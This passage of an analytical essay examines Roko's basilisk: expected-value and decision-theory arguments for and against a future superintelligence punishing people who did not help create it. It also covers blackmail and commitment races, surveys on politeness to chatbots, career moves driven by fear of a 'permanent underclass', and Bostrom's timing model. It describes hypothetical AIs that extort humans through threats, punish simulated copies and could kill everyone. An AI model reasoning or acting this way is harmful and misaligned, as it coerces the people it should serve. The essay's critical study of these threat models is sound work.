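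In Roko's post, the AI plays Bob and the donors play Alice. Only the AI has to reason in an unusual way. The donors act first, so their gifts would physically cause the AI to treat them better. Even a strict follower of causal decision theory would therefore pay if she were sure of the threat. Roko thought the AI would mainly target people who had considered his argument, because they would be best at predicting the AI's behavior. But accepting a logical decision theory does not commit anyone to paying, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people who follow their version of such a theory would resist blackmail.

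### The version without a benevolent AI

Yudkowsky objected that a benevolent AI would not torture people. Later writers avoided this objection by giving the AI some other goal, such as the paperclip-making in Bostrom's example. Their AI threatens people so that it will exist in more of the possible futures.

This AI has no moral reason to hurry, but it also has no scruples about cruelty. Roko's remedy, which was for well-meaning designers to choose a different goal, is less useful here because this AI may have a goal that nobody chose on purpose. Helping is also harder to defend. Giving in to Roko's AI would at least have brought forward something that saved lives, but donors who gave in to this one would be protecting themselves by exposing everyone else to a dangerous machine.

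### The argument in steps

Both versions rest on the same premises:

1. A superintelligence may one day exist that would benefit from people having helped to create it.
2. It will be able to find out who knew it might exist, and which of them helped.
3. It will be able to harm those who did not help, either in person or by making copies of them.
4. People today can predict its behaviour well enough for its willingness to punish to affect what they do.
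5. For that reason it will carry out the punishment, even though by then the past is fixed.
6. Helping lowers a person's own risk of punishment by enough to justify the cost.

The argument concludes that a person who understands all this should help the AI. The third premise includes copies to cover people who die before the AI arrives. *Roko's basilisk* points out that the threat of punishing a copy does not work on anyone who does not regard the copy's suffering as their own.

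Nobody has to be certain of the premises for the argument to go through. Let *p* be the chance that such an AI will exist, and *D* the harm it would do to someone it punished. Let *q*ₙ be the chance that it punishes a person who did not help, *q*ₕ the chance that it punishes a person who did, and *c* the cost of helping. Someone who does not help faces an expected loss of *p* × *q*ₙ × *D*. Someone who helps faces *p* × *q*ₕ × *D*, plus the cost *c*. Helping is the better choice when

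*p* × (*q*ₙ − *q*ₕ) × *D* > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is one in a million, that the punishment *D* is as bad as losing $1 billion, and that helping means donating $100. Multiplying *p* by *D* gives $1,000, so a person should help whenever *q*ₙ − *q*ₕ is more than 0.1. An AI that punished 50% of those who did not help and 30% of those who did would meet this condition. An AI that punished everybody would not, however severe the punishment, because helping would not change anyone's chance of being punished.

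With these numbers the argument can never justify spending more than $1,000, since the gap cannot be larger than 1, and Roko's AI would require far more than that. Someone with $20,000 a year to spare should give up even one year's money only if *p* were above 20 in a million, and then only if helping turned certain punishment into certain safety. A gift of $100 might not help either, because Roko's AI would also punish people who gave too little.

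Small changes in the guesses can reverse the answer. If the punishment is ten times worse, a gap of 0.01 is enough. Months after his post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and put the chance that they would harm him at about 1 in 500. If we use that figure for *p* × (*q*ₙ − *q*ₕ), the expected benefit of helping rises from at most $1,000 to $2,000,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures.

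### The comparison with Pascal's wager

If the imagined harm can be arbitrarily large, the argument starts to resemble Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is the best bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents his reasoning as a decision in which wagering on God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. An infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so even someone who thinks God very unlikely should wager on him.

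In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats thought experiments about superintelligence as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form without belonging to a religion. RationalWiki's editors suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" throughout the argument.

Unlike in Pascal's wager, the harm in the inequality is finite, so the probabilities matter, and a person can reasonably decline because *p* is too small. If *D* were infinite, any gap between *q*ₙ and *q*ₕ would justify any finite sacrifice, and the argument would work exactly like Pascal's. It would also face the best-known objection to the wager, that some other god, or some other AI, might punish the people who chose this one.

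Pascal's argument also promises a reward, so it does not require the misery of those who wager against God to be infinite. Scholars disagree about whether he thought it was. A person who accepts Pascal's argument stands to gain everything, but a person who hears Roko's can only lose by it, because the AI would have left them alone if they had never known.

Finally, helping to build an AI makes that AI more likely to exist, while wagering on God has no such effect. One small donor can ignore this, since a gift of $100 barely changes *p*. But *p* depends on what all the potential helpers do, and if none of them helped, there would be no AI to punish them.

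## What the punishment argument assumes, and why most who have studied it reject it

Roko's argument works only if all of its premises are true. Critics doubt that a superintelligence would have a reason to punish anyone, that people today could know whether it would, and that helping would make the helper safer. They seldom dispute that a superintelligence might one day exist, or that it could learn from donation records and old forum posts who had helped. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon (2023) reports knowing roughly 100 people who take acausal reasoning seriously and do not worry about this kind of threat. Raemon moderates LessWrong, and these are acquaintances, not a random sample. One LessWrong contributor defended the argument at length in April 2026. Readers voted the post down, but its writer answers most of the usual objections, some of them well.

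Helping is the better choice when *p* × (*q*ₙ − *q*ₕ) × *D* is more than the cost *c*, where *q*ₙ and *q*ₕ are the chances of punishment without and with helping. If *p* is one in a million, *D* is $1 billion and *c* is $100, then *q*ₙ − *q*ₕ has to be more than 0.1. Most of the objections lower one of these quantities, and one adds new terms.

### Punishing people once the AI exists

An AI that followed causal decision theory would punish no one, since punishment cannot change the past. That makes *q*ₙ zero, and then no threatened harm is large enough to justify helping. Roko's argument therefore requires an AI that follows a logical decision theory, because such an AI might punish people anyway.

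The same theories also give the victim a reason to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program once it starts. Since publication would hurt her too, she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory pays once the blackmail letter arrives, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends the letter because she predicts this, so a victim who would refuse even after receiving it rarely gets one.

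But refusing is worse than paying if the blackmailer misjudges more than 0.1% of refusers and starts the program anyway. People who would pay lose $1,000 every time, while refusers lose an average of $1,000,000 multiplied by her error rate. At an error rate of 0.09%, that is $900, so refusing is slightly better.

Roko's AI gains nothing by punishing a person who would refuse to help no matter what it threatened. For her, *q*ₙ is only the chance that the AI punishes her by mistake or out of spite. With the figures above, and if the AI never punishes helpers, refusing is better than donating $100 as long as *q*ₙ is below 10%.

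In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explained refusal as choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation one might face. Their example is a blackmailer who predicts what an AI will do from an old copy of its code. If the AI reasons causally, it sees no point in resolving to refuse, since its decision can't change what the old copy does. If it regards the copy's reasoning as its own, it resolves to refuse, expects the copy to do the same, and escapes the threat. But they conceded that nobody had a satisfactory formal theory of this reasoning, so they could not prove that it always defeats blackmail.

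Some philosophers think refusing to pay a blackmailer is irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. "Of course you should pay!", the referee writes, because the blackmail has already happened. The referee admits that neither side can prove the other wrong from premises both accept. A victim can also deter blackmailers without an unusual decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

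Another of the referee's examples is closer to the case of Roko's AI. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing, so the theory tells him to have them. Roko's AI would reason in a similar way, accepting a loss now so that its makers will have built it. The cases differ in that the father and son use the same theory, whereas the AI's makers only have to predict what the AI will do. Still, anyone who finds the son's reasoning absurd has a reason to doubt that a sensible AI would punish people. The referee's criticism therefore weakens the case for expecting punishment as well as the case for refusing.

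The remaining danger is that an AI does reason in Roko's way and some people are frightened enough to help it. Whether the AI gains from threatening people depends on how many give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a woman who can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 belonging to a man, and who demands $1,000 not to do so. If she is committed to carrying out the threat when he refuses, she gains on average only if the chance that he pays is above one in three. Most people who hear Roko's argument ignore it, so an AI that punished them all would carry out many punishments to gain a few helpers.

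However, a superintelligence might need very few of its resources to punish people. The contributor who defended the threat suggests that the AI could use even fewer by punishing people in only a small, random share of the possible worlds in which it exists. But this would also weaken the threat. If the AI punishes people in one world in a thousand, the gap between *q*ₙ and *q*ₕ is at most 0.001, a hundredth of the gap that would justify the $100.

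An AI might also commit itself to punishing before it considers whether anyone will give in. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares such situations to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both do so at once, they crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes that people commit to refusing before they simulate any powerful AI, so that the AI would have a reason to threaten only those who had not made that commitment. Its writer admits that this does not yet solve the problem of both sides racing to commit first.

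In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AIs to settle on similar ways of bargaining, so some might make commitments that lead to conflict. He also doubts that agents with acausal decision theories would end up with more resources than others. If he is right, there is less reason to expect a future AI to reason as Roko supposed. Refusal can make punishment unprofitable, but nobody has shown that every possible AI would notice the refusal in time.

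### Knowing whether the AI would follow through

In a 2014 comment that Raemon quotes, Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI would do best if people feared it and it never punished anyone, because it would get their help without using any resources to punish them. Punishing people benefits the AI only if they can tell an AI that would follow through from one that would not. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to do that, even if they tried.

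Suppose 1,000 people read Roko's argument and ten of them are frightened into donating. They donate because of the AI they imagine, which is the same whether or not the real AI will punish anyone. The real AI gets the ten donations either way, so it has no reason to punish anyone, and *q*ₙ falls towards zero.

The contributor replies that people do not need to understand a superintelligence fully, because the reasoning that decides whether it punishes them may be simple enough for a human to follow, and a sound argument is sound for both. People can also predict some things about minds that outperform their own. Someone who cannot predict a chess program's next move still knows that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen.

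This is a fair point about prediction in general, but it supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. One of the safest predictions about a capable AI is that it will not waste resources, and it would gain nothing by carrying out a threat that nobody could have distinguished from a bluff. One reader asked under Raemon's post why the AI would not punish people if that made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. It might, if their cooperation depended on what the AI would actually do, but Yudkowsky objects that people know too little about that for it to affect their decision.

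(Yudkowsky added that there were other obstacles, which he was keeping to himself in case somebody found a way round the ones he had published. Nobody can check arguments that they have not seen, so these should not count for much.)

Human ignorance would not protect AIs from one another. Another reader agreed that such threats probably fail against humans but worried about what would happen once AI systems exist and might be able to inspect each other's code. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies, disagree about what counts as bullying, and end up at war. That danger is a reason to design AI cautiously, but it gives nobody a selfish reason to help build it.

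### AIs that would punish the helpers

Roko's argument considers only one possible AI. Another might oppose the first and punish everyone who had helped it. Each possible AI adds a term to the left side of the inequality, and the term is negative for any AI more likely to punish people who helped than people who didn't.

If the first AI punishes 50% of those who did not help it and 30% of those who did, and a donor values that lower risk at $200, then a $100 donation is worthwhile. But a rival AI might punish 50% of the first AI's helpers and 30% of everyone else. If the rival is as likely to exist as the first AI, the donation raises one risk as much as it lowers the other, and the donor loses $100. Donating is worthwhile only if the rival is less than half as likely as the first AI.

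The contributor answers that the possibilities are not symmetrical, because an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to, so it would want help. But a rival AI would want to exist too, and donating to one company may help its AI arrive first and hold back a competitor's. An AI that wants to exist could therefore be hostile to some helpers and grateful to others.

The contributor's better reply is that AIs capable of acausal threats should also be capable of acausal agreements, and would gain more by coordinating than by making contradictory demands. For example, they might agree to punish only people who had helped no AI at all, and then the terms would no longer cancel.

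Distant civilizations might also agree not to threaten anyone. Raemon cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who expects that they would work out shared norms that almost all of them could accept, roughly as moral philosophers do. Raemon compares humanity among them to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who share a set of laws.

The contributor doubts that the laws would cover us. People accept that many animals are conscious and can suffer, yet they exclude animals from their moral agreements and kill and eat them in large numbers. AIs could exclude humans in a similar way. This is probably the strongest argument in the post, and Critch's norms are too speculative to rule it out. But people eat animals because they benefit from it, and an AI unrestrained by norms would still need a reason to punish anyone.

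Nobody knows what all the terms add up to, but that does not prove that they cancel exactly. If the harm is large, even a small imbalance matters. If the rival is 1% less likely than the first AI, helping is worth only $2 when *D* is $1 billion, but $2,000 when *D* is $1 trillion. The objection from rival AIs is therefore much weaker if the imagined harm has no upper limit.

### Enormous harms and tiny probabilities

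Reasoning about unlimited harms and rewards leads to absurd advice in other cases too. In a 2009 dialogue by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. However small the chance that the mugger will keep his promise, as long as it is above zero, some reward is large enough to make the deal look worthwhile. So the mugger keeps raising his offer until he promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

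Yudkowsky had named the problem Pascal's mugging two years earlier. In his version, the mugger threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets five dollars. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will give their money to whoever threatens the most people.

One remedy is to deny that outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad, which caps *D*. Another is to treat claims as less likely the more extravagant they are. If *p* falls tenfold whenever *D* rises tenfold, their product stays at $1,000 however large the threat. Both remedies are open to dispute. For example, a strict enough penalty on extravagant claims would make people reject them even when the evidence was overwhelming. So Pascal's mugging is a good reason to distrust Roko's argument when it relies on an enormous *D*, but it does not identify the mistake in the argument.

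The contributor argues that Roko's AI is unlike the mugger because the mugger's powers have no known source, whereas people alive now could create a superintelligence within decades. This is right about superintelligence in general, but there is no similar evidence that a superintelligence would treat its helpers better than everyone else, which is what the gap between *q*ₙ and *q*ₕ measures.

The contributor also argues that a person should not ignore even a 0.1% chance of sufficiently painful torture, since nothing matters more than avoiding it. This is the mugger's reasoning, and anyone who accepted it would have to obey whoever threatened the worst torture, including someone who threatened it as a punishment for building AI. Ordinary fear of an AI catastrophe does not depend on this reasoning, because people such as Amodei put the probability at 10% or more.

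### Whether a copy would be you

If the AI is built after a person has died, it can only punish a copy of them. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes the writer Tom Chivers for the usual reasoning that a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you. The blogger replies that a simulated character who happens to have your name should not frighten you.

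To make a perfect copy of you, the AI would need information that is lost when a brain decays. If it had only your emails, photographs and forum posts, it could probably make no more than a person who resembled you. Philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect copy would be the same person.

Someone who cares about a copy's suffering a tenth as much as her own should divide *D* by ten. This lowers the most that helping could be worth to her from $1,000 to $100. A $100 donation would at best break even, and only if the AI punished everyone who had not helped and nobody who had.

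This objection doesn't apply to people who are still alive when the AI arrives. An unselfish person might also want to protect the copy, as she would a stranger. But concern for the AI's possible victims is a reason to stop people from building it.

The idea of a powerful being that raises the dead to punish them is much older than computers, and the blogger calls the basilisk a story about a vengeful God. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler points out that the community that produced it hopes to perfect human rationality and derides religion, yet has returned to religious stories. The resemblance may help explain why the argument can frighten people who do not believe in hell, but it does not make the premises false.

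### What happens if nobody helps

Because *p* depends on how many people give in, each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose that building Roko's AI takes the help of at least 500 out of 1,000 people, and that each helper gives up $100,000. If the AI is built, it spares the helpers and does $10 million worth of harm to each of the others. Except in the rare case where one person's help is decisive, each of the 1,000 faces the following losses.

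| | Too few others help, so there is no AI | Enough others help, so the AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| **She helps** | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **She refuses** | $0 | $10 million |

This is a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing her choice alone. If everyone refuses, there is no AI and nobody loses anything. If everyone helps, each person loses $100,000, and anyone who stopped helping would lose $10 million instead. A person therefore does best by refusing if she expects the others to refuse, and by helping if she expects them to help. The contributor calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma one choice is best whatever the others do.

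The better outcome can be fragile. With these figures, a person should help if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that enough others will, since 1% of $10 million is $100,000. If the punishment were severe enough, people could frighten one another into building something none of them wanted. They are much safer if they know nearly everyone refuses.

If the AI's existence depends heavily on people helping out of fear, they can prevent it by refusing together. But companies are already building AI for profit and other reasons, and will not stop because a few frightened people refuse to help. An AI that would be built anyway has little reason to threaten people or punish those who resisted it, because their fear has little effect on whether it exists. The companies are also not trying to build an AI that punishes people, so it would have to turn out that way by accident.

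The contributor still concludes that a rational person who has thought deeply enough about the threat would try to speed up AI, but allows that refusing might be morally right. The harm to other people could be much larger than the benefit to the helper. In the example with a single AI, a $100 donation was worth $200 to the donor. If the donation also raises *p* by one in ten billion, it adds only 3 cents to the donor's own expected loss. But if a million other people know about the AI and refuse to help it, the donation adds 5 cents to each person's expected loss, or $50,000 in total.

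## Milder self-protective reasons, and whether anyone acts on them

People can try to protect themselves from AI without accepting any of Roko's reasoning. They might be polite to chatbots in case a later system looks back at how people treated its predecessors. They might buy or earn a share of an AI company before their own work loses its value, or hope that a powerful AI will treat humanity about as well as humanity treated it. These motives rely on ordinary cause and effect, but only the wish for a share gives people much reason to fund or build AI.

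### Politeness to chatbots

Someone who is polite to a chatbot out of caution assumes that future AI systems may hold power and have records of old conversations. Politeness avoids one of the main objections to Roko's argument, which is that a rival AI might punish people for funding its competitor, because it is hard to imagine an AI that would punish them for saying "please". Being polite also takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone to give up their savings, so even a tiny chance that it helps could make it worthwhile.

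The chance that being polite to an AI now would protect someone from a later one is probably tiny. A company would have to keep the conversations, and the later system would have to match them to the right person and care about manners. An AI that could do this could presumably also tell who had been polite only out of fear. Politeness also does nothing to speed up AI development, and people who worry about a resentful AI would be safer if it arrived late or never.

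Many people say they are polite to AI, though the share depends on whom pollsters ask and how they word the question. The figures below come from two polls by the market-research firm Talker Research, a survey by the publisher Future in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, a YouGov survey reported by KnowTechie, and Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025).

| Survey | Who answered | Share who say they are polite |
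|---|---|---|
| Talker Research, June 2024 | 2,000 Americans | 44% |
| Future, December 2024 | 510 Americans and 518 Britons, about half of whom use AI | 67% of American AI users, 71% of British ones |
| YouGov, June–July 2025 | over 12,000 AI users in 17 countries | 43%, "regularly" |
| Ipsos, July 2025 | 1,807 British adults | 67%, "always" or "sometimes" |
| Talker Research, March 2026 | 2,000 American office workers who have used AI | 86% |

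In Future's survey, 18% of polite AI users in the United States and 17% in Britain said they were polite in case of a robot uprising. That is 12% of AI users, or about 60 of the 1,028 people surveyed. The percentages in TechRadar would fit a single question with four answers: polite because it is nice, polite in case of an uprising, impolite to save time, and impolite because there is no point. If so, polite people had only two reasons to choose from, and some may have picked the uprising as a joke. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* calls the fear "tongue-in-cheek".

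Other surveys found more ordinary reasons for being polite to AI. In a 2024 Talker Research poll, 68% of Americans who were polite to AI said "it's just my way". In the Ipsos survey, 36% of British adults thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely, which is a selfish reason but unrelated to future rulers. In the 2024 poll, 39% of Americans thought AI would one day take our past behaviour towards it into account "somehow". This is the closest result to a widespread belief in an AI that remembers, but the wording is too vague to show that they expected punishment.

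People are also much less polite to AI in practice than they say. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations with AI and found it blunt in 81.5%, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. Because the study counted conversations rather than people, someone who says "thank you" once a week could count as polite in a survey but blunt in nearly every chat. Still, even if fear explained every polite or deferential conversation, it would explain only 6% of the total.

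### A share of AI before work loses its value

Fear of becoming poor is a much better documented reason for joining the AI industry. In 2025 and 2026, people in Silicon Valley began to talk about escaping the "permanent underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) described the idea in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay for the New York Times. People supposedly have a short time to build wealth before AI and robots can replace human labour completely. After that, the rich will have machines to work for them, everyone else will live on welfare, and nobody will be able to move up. In Mint's *Why the tech world thinks the American dream is dying*, a young man in the start-up scene calls the present "the last chance to build generational wealth". (Posts on social media credited Nvidia's Jensen Huang with a similar warning, but he never gave it.)

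A stake in AI protects its owner only if human labour permanently loses most of its value while property keeps its value. According to Sun, most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass. Most economic research does support a weaker claim, that mass automation would reduce workers' bargaining power and their share of income. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the Bank of America Institute have found that this share is already falling in the United States while profits grow. But workers' total income can rise even as their share falls, if the economy grows enough. If labour's share fell from 60% to 50% while the economy grew by half, workers as a group would earn 25% more.

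Westenberg, in *The “Permanent Underclass” is a myth*, blames the idea on anxiety among AI enthusiasts who read about the technology all day, and points out that such predictions have repeatedly failed. That record is a good reason for doubt, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that could do nearly every job, including the new ones displaced workers would otherwise move into, because no earlier machine could do that.

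The assumption about property is just as uncertain. Musk has said that money may have no purpose once resources stop being scarce, and that people need not save for retirement. If he is right, people won't need AI shares. The shares would also be useless if AI killed everyone. Governments could also share out the gains. In 2021 Altman proposed heavy taxes on land and the shares of AI companies. In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Silicon Valley's warnings about an underclass when she called for new taxes on wealth and data centres, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Redistribution like this would make shares less valuable and reduce the risk of not owning any. A private stake is therefore most useful if AI replaces workers, the law still protects shareholders, and governments do little for everyone else.

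People can want this protection without wanting AI to come sooner. A worker with few savings would be better off if AI arrived later, because she would have longer to save. Seeking protection doesn't always fund AI either, since buying AI shares from another investor gives the company no new money. But many people who fear falling into the underclass take jobs at AI companies, where their work may help cause the job losses they fear. Once they own a lot of stock, they also stand to gain from faster progress. The fear can therefore lead people to speed up AI even if they would have preferred it to develop slowly.

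There is good evidence that some people act on this motive. In a June 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sun said young workers had often told her they sought jobs at AI companies specifically because they feared being trapped in a permanent underclass. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her for the Times essay that people see few future opportunities to make money, and that some take the work even if they find it distasteful.

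Many people would join AI companies for the pay alone, so the best evidence of self-protective motives comes from people who give something up to join sooner. A friend of Sun's at Berkeley said that about half of her cohort of doctoral students had decided to leave early for AI companies. Suppose a student needs three more years to finish her doctorate. By staying, she would give up 7.5% of her time in a well-paid job if she expects to work for 40 years, but 60% if she thinks human labour will be worth little in five years. The belief that human labour will soon lose its value could explain why students leave early, but so could the fear that salaries will fall or that the most interesting research will be over.

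Nobody knows how common the motive is. Sun's essay drew on more than 50 interviews, according to her *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026), but she did them for a story, not as a representative sample. She told 80,000 Hours that the phrase "permanent underclass" is in many ways "an edgy joke" and that most people do not literally believe in one. They may only believe that jobs will become scarce and that it would be better to be rich by then, but that would be enough to change where they work.

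### Hoping that AI will return the favour

Some writers hope that a powerful AI will be kind to people if people set it a good example. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, imagines a conscious superintelligence that expects to be succeeded by something even more powerful. The superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its successor will treat it well, an idea he calls "recurprocity". Van Belle is highly confident in this principle but admits that no empirical evidence supports it.

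The idea assumes that the successor will follow precedent. If the successor is much stronger than the first AI, it may have no reason to care how the first AI behaved, and the first AI would then gain nothing by setting an example. An AI that cared only about paperclips would give its successor the same goal if it could, and would not need mercy. Humanity's record is also mixed, since people protect some animals and farm others in misery.

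Van Belle includes a scorecard of how an AI might judge humanity's part in creating it. Humanity scores best for the capital it has invested, well for building the infrastructure, and badly for the purposes of AI systems and the quality of their training data. An investor could take the top mark as a reason to invest more, but Van Belle doubts that an AI would feel it owed its makers anything merely for making it. Most of his practical advice is about how people build AI. He recommends cleaner training data, green energy, fair labour and better goals, all of which are compatible with going slowly. He also urges well-meaning developers not to hold back too much, but his reason is that less scrupulous ones are pressing ahead, not that an AI would be grateful.

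Other people have appealed to future AIs directly. In 2023, James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a letter asking them to spare humanity, and Chakrabarti (2025) revised it. The writers hope that developers will include the letter in the text they use to train models, so that an AI will read it before it is powerful enough to replace people. It gives the AI selfish reasons for restraint:

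- Bringing humanity back after destroying it would be expensive.
- The AI might be living in a simulation that its designers built to test how it treats people.
- If it spares its creators, the agents it creates may be more likely to spare it.

In return, the letter's writers promise to be kind to any AI they think deserves moral concern. They ask AIs for mercy but do not ask people to build AI faster. Training text influences how models behave, so the letter could conceivably have some effect, but it would be a tiny part of any model's training data. The writers concede that a capable AI will probably already know their arguments and be able to refute them. Chakrabarti calls the attempt "quixotic", though perhaps more dignified than doing nothing.

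### Whether anyone has acted on Roko's argument

There is no documented case of a founder or funder supporting AI out of fear that a future AI would punish them. No survey appears to have measured how many people believe Roko's argument. The politeness surveys are a poor substitute, because a person can worry about a robot uprising without thinking that robots will punish people who failed to help build them.

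The people closest to the original discussion thought very few people believed in the basilisk. Gwern, a writer and longtime LessWrong member, reported that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they didn't know anyone who was. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody had "actually been bitten by it".

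Some readers seem to have been distressed, though the 2010 reports of nightmares and psychological harm are second-hand, and neither mentions anyone giving money because of the fear. The closest recorded example of someone acting on it is Roko's lottery plan, which he said he was following while he argued against building such an AI.

The best-known person with a connection to the basilisk is Elon Musk. In 2018 he thought of a pun combining it with rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style, then looked it up online and found that the musician Grimes had already used it for a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. He wrote to her and they became a couple, The Conversation reports. The story shows that Musk had heard of the argument and thought it was good material for a joke, but it isn't evidence that he believed it. He had also helped found OpenAI more than two years before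 he thought of the pun.

A donor who gave money out of fear that a future AI would punish them might be too embarrassed to admit it, so a few small gifts could have gone unnoticed. The fear is less likely to have influenced large sums or many careers. In the internal Microsoft emails that have become public, executives were frightened of Google, not of a future AI. Researchers have also told Sun off the record why they build something they think is dangerous. Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, lists the motives Sun found as hope for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, fear of the underclass and, in a smaller group, the wish for a worthy successor to humanity, and does not mention fear of punishment.

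## The belief that AI will save lives and that delay costs them

Many people who build or fund AI say they hope it will save lives. If it could cure the diseases that kill tens of millions of people every year, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented, and anyone who sped it up would do a great deal of good. Someone can believe this and also believe that AI might kill everyone, if they expect the benefit to be larger. Whether it is larger depends on how much safer AI would become if people waited, and on some plausible assumptions, the wish to save lives is a reason to go slower.

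### Medical hopes among builders and investors

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". But he does not conclude that AI should be built as fast as possible. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development undesirable, partly because of the benefits people would lose.

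In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), who co-founded one of the wealthiest venture capital firms, takes a much harder line. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) responded by asking who was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and by raising the lives that AI could end. The second objection is more damaging. If delaying a technology that would have saved people is murder, then rushing one that kills them must be too, so calling delay murder does not establish whether delaying or rushing AI would be worse.

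Some investors also hope for much longer lives. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) mention in *Pathways to AGI* that Sam Altman has backed Retro Bioscience, a start-up trying to extend healthy human life, and that commentators have linked its business to a private OpenAI model. The investment shows that Altman is interested in longevity, but it is weak evidence that he builds AI to live longer, and he may simply expect the company to make money.

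*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about a distant, transformed future attract investment because nobody can check them now. Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years is less open to this criticism, since people will be able to check it by the mid-2030s. Promises that people will live for centuries are much harder to test.

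### What a year of delay costs

The argument for speed is clearest on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill 8.2 billion people, and the loss of their possible descendants would not make it worse.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI will either end all these deaths as soon as it arrives or kill everybody. Delaying it by a year then means 62 million more deaths, and is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety work would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, waiting would save 82 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost to the delay. If the risk fell only to 9.5%, waiting would save 41 million,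 too few to make up for those deaths.

The assumptions are extreme, so it helps to relax them one at a time:

- **AI prevents only some deaths.** If it would prevent half of them, a year's delay costs 31 million lives, and the required cut in risk falls to about 0.38 points.
- **The catastrophe would have killed some of the same people.** If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a fifth of those who die while waiting would have died anyway. The required cut is then about 0.6 points.
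- **Waiting has dangers of its own.** If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, and AI would remove that danger, the required cut rises by about 0.1 points.
- **Years of life count, instead of lives.** Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose they would each have had ten more years with better medicine, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. The required cut falls to about 0.19 points. If AI could make old people young again, however, they would lose as much by dying as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.75.

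None of these changes makes the required cut in risk very large. If two years of waiting would halve a 10% risk, the delay would save 410 million lives on average and lose about 124 million. Amodei puts the risk at between 10% and 25% and believes a year or two could reduce it greatly, so by his own figures the medical argument supports slowing down. Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.5% should not wait even one year, because safety work could not reduce it by the required 0.75 points. Two people who care equally about curing cancer can therefore disagree about whether to slow down because they estimate the risk differently.

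### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about superintelligence, works out this trade-off in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison between building AI and playing Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will kill him without it. He may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon if he can survive that long.

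Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

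A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the paper's arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% an extra-long life. Bostrom replied that the model only shows when average life expectancy goes up, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable.

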